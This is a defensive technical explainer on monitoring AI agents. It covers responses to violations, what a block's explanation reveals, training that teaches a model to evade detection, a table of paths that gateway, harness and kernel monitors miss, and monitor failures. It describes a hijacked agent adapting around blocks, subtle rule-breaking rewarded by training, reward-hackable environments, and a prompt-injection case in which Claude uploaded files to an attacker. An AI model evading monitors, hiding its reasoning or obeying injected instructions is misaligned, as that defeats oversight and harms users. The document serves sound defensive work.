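An alert alone comes too late to stop the transfer, which takes only 100 seconds. Alerts work better for harm that builds up over hours, such as hidden mining, but only if the person who receives them takes them seriously. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the correct warnings as false alarms.

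Slowing the command makes the alert useful because most of the records are still there when the person looks. Slowing it doesn't help against a theft that needs only one message, such as uploading a private key.

Blocking, killing the process and ending the session all prevent the transfer if the monitor acts before the first record leaves. A blocked process still holds the records and can try another host. Killing the process prevents this, but a hijacked model can start another. Ending the session stops the model too, but files the agent has written may still contain a harmful script, so the operator should keep them for inspection and not let the next session run them.

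Ending a session is worthwhile if the damage it prevents outweighs the work it may waste. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, D the further damage that ending the session would prevent compared with killing one process, and W the value of the lost work. The operator should then end the session if pD > (1 − p)W, or

p > W / (D + W)

If stopping the agent would lose $50 of work and letting it continue could leak data worth $10,000, a 0.5% chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify stopping it. If the agent could only spoil a file worth $50, the alarm should be more likely real than false. Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, so a lighter response is usually right for minor violations.

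Repeated violations are a sign that a real attack is more likely, which is a good reason to start with light responses and make them stricter. Argus does this with its budget of ten interventions, and auto mode does it by asking a question after three blocks. If the first false alarm ended a session, an attacker could also easily disrupt work at any time by planting text that triggers one.

The agent should also be able to stop the run. In the January incident, a working abort command would probably have ended the run before it reached another organisation's systems, and the only work lost would have been on a task that had become impossible.

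### What an explanation gives away

An agent that knows why a monitor stopped it can correct itself. ActPlane's tests showed this for project rules, and AgentCgroup's messages are meant to help agents do the same for memory. But a hijacked agent receives the same explanation. If it learns that the monitor refused an upload because the host was unknown, it may look for a host on the permitted list. Mythos 5 changed its actions after blocks in this way, though Anthropic saw only relatively simple changes and no sophisticated attack on auto mode.

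How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on the check. Argus's fixed checks should hold even if the attacker knows them, because knowing the list of rights doesn't let the attacker add to it. The auditor is more vulnerable. Suppose each new variation of a forbidden upload has a 5% chance of getting past it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 14% with three attempts and 40% with ten (1 − 0.95^10). Argus stores the auditor's verdicts for the session, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating the same operation, but changing the destination or file counts as a new attempt.

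The operator can limit the risk by explaining the rule and the permitted alternative without revealing how the violation was detected. "Run the tests before committing" helps an honest agent but gives an attacker little information. A message with the auditor's confidence score and the threshold would show a hostile agent how close it had come to passing. When a violation suggests an injection, such as sending out a credential, it is safer to refuse without explanation and send the details to the operator. It also makes sense to set a smaller budget for these violations than for a forgotten test run.

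A hostile script can adapt to a blocked operation even if it isn't told why the operation was blocked. The kernel returns an error code, and the script can react within microseconds, for example by trying a list of other hosts. Killing the process on the first serious violation ends that search. The next attempt then has to come through the model, which is slower and leaves a record in the conversation.

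### Training against a monitor

An agent that is blocked can change its approach within a session, and training can make that change permanent. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning breaks a rule in two ways, equally often, and each violation earns one point if undetected and zero if detected. The monitor detects the obvious way 95% of the time and the subtle way 20%. The obvious way earns an average of 0.05 points and the subtle way 0.8, so training strengthens the subtle one. If the model ends up using only the subtle way, the share of violations the monitor detects falls from 57.5% to 20%. The operator's records would show far fewer violations, although the model breaks the rule as often as before.

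Anthropic says it adapted its real-time classifier for training in a way that gives the model no incentive to evade it, but it doesn't explain how. Leaving detected runs out of the training data, instead of giving them a score of zero, would not be enough, because undetected violations would still earn full points and training would still favour them.

The same concern applies to a model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries not to train on it, because doing so might teach the model to hide what it is really thinking. But Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused some runs to train on it by accident. This matters for monitoring because the review of the internal research model's run would probably have failed without an honest description of the harm.

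A better remedy is to make sure that breaking the rule brings no reward, so that training doesn't favour a hidden way of breaking it. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments during that time for problems such as broken tasks or scores that a model could obtain by cheating, and put them back into use only after repairing them.

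The operator can also keep a separate monitor that never influences a score. If the training monitor reports fewer violations each week while the separate one reports as many as before, the model is probably learning to avoid detection, and the operator should stop the training run before relying on either count. The separate monitor should use different evidence, such as network records instead of the model's messages, because a model that learns to deceive one reader of its messages may also deceive a similar one.

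## Which actions a monitor sees and which it misses

Network records and the model's messages come from different places in the system, and a monitor at either place misses some of the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks for a weekly sales summary, and the agent runs `python report.py`, which reads a customer table and sends a file to a server. The harness can check the command line, but not what the script does. A monitor in the kernel can check which file the script opens and which address it contacts, but these events don't show that the user wanted a summary. A gateway, which is a proxy between the harness and the servers that provide its tools, receives nothing because the harness runs the shell itself.

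### Four places for a check

| Position | What reaches it | What it can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tool calls that the operator routes through it | The tool's name and arguments | Local commands and direct network connections |
| Harness | Tool calls that the harness carries out | The same, plus the session | What a program does once it is running |
| Library in the agent's process | Calls made through code that includes the check | Up to the whole conversation, depending on the design | Code without the check, and separate programs |
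| Kernel | File, process and network operations of the monitored processes | Paths, addresses and the ancestry of processes | The purpose of an action, and changes in a process's own memory |

If another company hosts the agent, the operator controls none of these positions and can add a check only where that company allows one.

How much a monitor can read determines which rules it can enforce. An operator can forbid some actions outright, such as contacting a known malicious server. But whether to allow an email can depend on whether the agent has read customer records, and whether to allow a deletion can depend on whether the user asked for it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed standard for such monitors, concludes that a kernel monitor alone can't make these decisions. A gateway can make some of them, but it needs the user's original request to recognise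 a legitimate deletion.

A kernel monitor can determine whether an agent is sending data out after reading sensitive files. ActPlane does this with labels, although Errico's specification says kernel monitors can't. To judge whether the user asked for the data to be sent, a kernel monitor also needs the user's request, which Argus captures.

A monitor in the harness can read more, but it can't follow what a program does after it starts. In May 2026, the open-source foundation CNCF described Prempti, an experimental monitor that checks each tool call against rules before the call runs. If an agent writes, compiles and starts a malicious program, Prempti records the compiler command and the program's name, but not what the program does. In the ActPlane tests by Zheng and colleagues, tool-call monitors resolved almost none of the violations that the agent triggered through a harmless-looking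 file.

Two actions with very different consequences can look identical to a monitor in the kernel. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines a research project in which the compiler may read certain source files but the coding agent may not. The compiler runs under the agent's account as a child of the agent's shell, so none of the four mechanisms in the study could distinguish the two reads at the file. The compiler turns the contents into object code on the same machine, while the agent sends them to its model. A monitor can tell the reads apart if the compiler runs in a separate container under another account. The agent must not control the build instructions there, because it could change them to print a protected file.

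### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, predict which actions reach a check at each position and then measure some of them. They list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and compare eight designs:

- no checks
- a gateway for tool calls over HTTP, the protocol of the web
- the same gateway, with direct network access blocked
- a gateway in front of all tool servers, with direct network access blocked
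- the harness's own permission system
- that permission system together with a gateway
- a policy engine in the agent's process
- a monitor in the kernel

The table gives their predictions for the most informative designs. The predictions are identical for the harness's permission system, its combination with a gateway, and the policy engine, so these share a column. "Checked" means that the action reaches a point where the monitor decides on it. "Missed" means that the action takes effect without a decision. "Blocked" means that something outside the monitor's policy, such as a network filter, stops the action.

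| Path | HTTP gateway | Gateway for all tools, network blocked | Harness or agent's process | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only changes the harness's memory | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
| File or network operation by the harness itself | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Program that ends with the tool call | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| Background process that outlives the tool call | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
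| Direct network connection | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| Request to a local service | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| Tool call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call through pipes | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call through another local channel | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool call made by another tool | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
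| Work passed to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job passed to a scheduler or background service | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | Missed | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Other kinds of request to a tool server | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server to the harness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

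Five paths avoid every check above the kernel: operations by the harness itself, background processes, requests to local services, scheduled jobs and requests from tool servers. A monitor in the kernel could check 13 paths unconditionally. It could check scheduled jobs only if a hook intercepts them when they run. The only path it misses entirely is a tool that works purely in the harness's memory, which the harness can check.

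Some of these predictions are debatable. The example for operations by the harness itself is Claude Code's file tools, but Anthropic says Claude Code has required approval for writes since its launch, so the harness can check the request even if it can't check the resulting file operation. Another prediction is that a harness check combined with a gateway misses tool calls made by other tools, although a gateway alone may check them. That looks like a mistake, since adding a check shouldn't reduce the gateway's coverage. Toyoda and colleagues developed the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete.

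### What the kernel monitor checked in practice

A monitor's own log doesn't show the actions it missed, so the researchers also recorded kernel activity during every run with Tracee, an eBPF-based tool, and compared it with the monitor's decisions. They counted an action as bypassed if it appeared in the kernel record but the monitor had made no decision about it. They replayed the same 15 actions under each design without a language model, so differences between designs couldn't come from the model's choices.

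| Monitor | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harness permissions and a gateway | All checked | All bypassed |
| ActPlane in the kernel | All bypassed | Six checked and allowed, one checked and denied, one bypassed |

ActPlane checked seven actions and missed eight. It denied one action, an attempt to start a program, by killing the program as it began. The two monitors missed mostly different actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15.

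The one remaining action was a message sent by UDP, a protocol that doesn't require a program to set up a connection first. Toyoda and colleagues attribute the miss to a documented gap in ActPlane's hooks. The kernel handles UDP messages, so a monitor there can check them if, like Argus, it has a hook for sending as well as one for connecting.

The 13 paths are therefore the most that a monitor in the kernel can cover, and the hooks an operator installs determine how many it does cover. Toyoda and colleagues say their runs confirmed the predictions for the actions they tested. For ActPlane, this holds only if the predictions are read as upper limits, because the two kinds of tool call it missed are among the 13 paths. Adding a hook for tool calls would reduce what ActPlane misses, but the kernel would still handle those calls as data on a pipe or network connection, without the identity of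 the tool or session.

The 15 measured actions also used only four of the 15 paths in the table of predictions: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls through pipes, operations by the harness itself and direct network connections. The predictions for the other 11 paths, including every "depends", are based only on analysis. "Checked" means only that the monitor made a decision, which may have been wrong.

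### Actions that take effect later

A check on a tool call can't cover what happens after the call has returned. For example, an agent may start a test server in the background and leave it running. A kernel monitor can follow the server if, like Argus, it registers each new process from the first instruction and keeps that process on its list after the parent exits. The harness can kill leftover processes through their cgroup.

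Scheduled jobs are harder to connect to the agent that created them. Suppose a hijacked agent schedules a job that sends out data every night. The machine's scheduler, which has been running since the machine started, launches the job as its own child process. AgentSight couldn't connect the job to the agent, because the job doesn't descend from the agent's process and runs hours after the model's reply.

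Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, solve this with labels that identify individual exchanges with the model:

1. The agent sends a new prompt to its model, and AgentLoupe gives the exchange a number.
2. The number passes to the processes that carry out the reply, and from them to the files they write.
3. The scheduler later opens the schedule or runs the script, and the number passes from the file to the process.
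4. The job connects to an outside machine, and AgentLoupe records the connection under the number of the original exchange.

AgentLoupe can identify the prompt that led to the job, while Agent-Warden's single label would show only that the job was related to the agent. AgentLoupe gives a later prompt a new number linked to the earlier one, so that a long session doesn't merge into a single chain of events.

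In one of two case studies, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled job that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. In the other, an agent in one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that agents read when they start, and an agent in a later session carried it out. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. These cases show the method can work, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a link or connects unrelated events.

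Over five runs per task, AgentLoupe made exploring a code repository 4.5% slower, writing code 8.0% slower and compiling a project 7.7% slower. Without label passing, the slowdowns were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%, so most of the slowdown appears to come from passing labels.

A nightly job may also remain after its label is lost. AgentLoupe keeps labels in kernel memory, so a restart would probably erase them, as it does Agent-Warden's. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the label on disk with the file, but this takes extra work to maintain.

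AgentLoupe only observes, so it would identify the cause after the data had left. Argus follows only the agent's process tree, so it would miss the scheduled job itself. But it would hold the earlier change to the schedule for a decision, because the schedule is outside the agent's working folder.

That doesn't help with files inside the working folder that a trusted program later runs outside the sandbox, such as Git hooks, editor tasks and agent settings. Argus lets the agent change files in that folder freely. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking the agent from changing any such configuration files, even if the user approves the change in the editor. It also recommends running hooks and tool start-up scripts inside the sandbox, and rebuilding long-lived sandboxes regularly, for example weekly. Miner relays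 a recommendation to treat these files as code and review them before anyone opens the project.

A monitor that keeps labels for the whole machine could connect a file the agent wrote to the program that runs it. But the labels aren't copied with the file, so if the agent commits a harmful script and a colleague runs it on another computer, no label there connects the script to the agent. In that case, reviewing the commit is the best chance to catch the script.

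### Blind spots and their remedies

Some operations reach the kernel without the system calls that a monitor usually watches. A program using io_uring places requests in memory it shares with the kernel, which can carry out many of them without a separate system call for each. A program can also change a memory-mapped file by writing to its own memory. Cui and colleagues list both as invisible to Agent-Warden.

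A monitor can fix this by checking at the security hook for opening a file, which runs before any of these reads or writes. Argus labels a process as soon as it opens a sensitive file, so the label applies however the process then reads the contents. An operator can also switch io_uring off for sandboxed programs, because few ordinary scripts need it.

The kernel can't separate activities inside one process either. If a harness serves several users from a single process, kernel events alone don't show which user's session caused a file access. Argus assumes that each task has its own process tree. The operator can meet this assumption by giving every session its own process, and can also move tools out of the harness into processes of their own. Tools that must run inside the harness can only be monitored by a check in the harness.

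A monitor can also miss actions inside remote services. ActPlane missed 28 unsafe actions in its safety test, and some were uploads or database changes inside a service's container. The rules were correct, but the agent achieved the same effect through a route that ActPlane did not hook. The service's own logs could have revealed these uploads and changes.

Anthropic describes a similar problem in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's address was permitted. Anthropic now runs a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to that machine. The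 check happens there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request made with the attacker's key from any other customer's request.

Strong isolation can also hide actions from a monitor. Claude Cowork's virtual machine kept out the security software that companies install on their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. A company that needs live monitoring has to run a monitor inside the virtual machine and send its records out.

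A side channel carries information through something other than ordinary data, such as the length of pauses between actions. Side channels are out of scope for both ActPlane and Agent-Warden. Even a slow one can matter, since a 256-bit key leaks in 26 seconds at ten bits per second. A more reliable defence is to keep the key away from untrusted code and to keep programs that could observe the signal off the same machine. Errico also warns of simpler leaks through error messages and debug logs, where filtering the output helps.

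### Failures of the monitor itself

A monitor may not start. ActPlane 0.1.8 worked for Toyoda and colleagues on Linux 6.17, but its eBPF programs failed to load on versions 6.8 and 7.0. A routine system update could therefore leave an agent without its monitor. The harness should refuse to start the agent until the monitor has loaded, and the operator should test the monitor on a new kernel before installing the update everywhere.

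A monitor can also run without enforcing the intended rules. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* reports that GitHub released a settings checker for its Copilot assistant in September 2026 because malformed or unsupported settings can prevent policies from taking effect. Copilot's new local sandbox returns an error when it can't be applied, while some tools continue without protection. The sandbox doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote machines, so an operator also has to check where each policy applies.

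Protection may also start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before Claude Code had asked for the user's consent. In one, opening a project was enough to run a command from its settings file. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. Argus avoids a similar gap by holding risky operations until it has captured the user's request.

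An overloaded monitor can lose events, and the consequences depend on its design. When its buffer is full, Argus refuses any risky operation it can't record, so a flood of events may interrupt the agent's work but can't let such an operation through. Argus can still lose records of less risky operations, such as ordinary file reads. If its controlling process crashes, held processes stay stopped. This is sensible for protecting valuable data, but it means a fault in the monitor can halt every agent that depends on it.

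A kernel monitor needs extensive rights on the machine, so a flaw in it could do more damage than the agent it watches. Kashyap and colleagues reduce this risk by running Argus's controlling process under a separate account, outside the agent's process tree, and by denying the agent the right to load eBPF programs. Argus detected all 15 attacks on the monitor with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.1, but only 11 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine with GLM-5.2. None of the attacks disabled Argus, which suggests that the separation protected it even when detection failed.

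Prempti avoids the risk by running without administrator rights. But it runs in the user's session, so a hijacked script under the same account could probably stop it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the privileged part of a monitor small. ActPlane keeps the program that translates its rules outside the privileged part, and a mistake in that program can weaken only the rules an agent sets for itself.

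### Testing with an action that must fail

Even a monitor that has started may not be enforcing its rules yet. guardscope therefore begins every run with a readiness test:

1. The test program starts the monitor and loads its policy.
2. It attempts one action that the policy forbids.
3. It confirms that the monitor refused the action and that the refusal appears in the collected log.
4. Only then does it start the 15 measured actions.

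If it began earlier, actions that the monitor would have checked a moment later would count as bypassed. As in the test of `pids.max`, a refusal without a matching record may have another cause. A monitor can also report a refusal when the action succeeds anyway. During the measured run, guardscope therefore accepts a denial only if the kernel record contains no sign that the action took place.

A monitor that refuses an action on one path may still miss it on another. ActPlane had to pass the readiness test before its run could begin, and it still missed eight of the 15 actions. An operator should attempt a forbidden action by every path that matters, for example through a tool call, from a script, from a background process and from a job scheduled to run a minute later. Each action should be harmless if it succeeds, such as reading a decoy file. The operator should also attempt a permitted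 action, because a monitor that refuses everything would otherwise pass the test.

Convective recommends scripting these attempts and repeating them after every change, since a tool update can silently disable a working rule. Repeating them during long runs would also reveal a monitor that has crashed or stopped logging. The harness should run the script and read the results itself, because a hijacked agent could report refusals that never happened.
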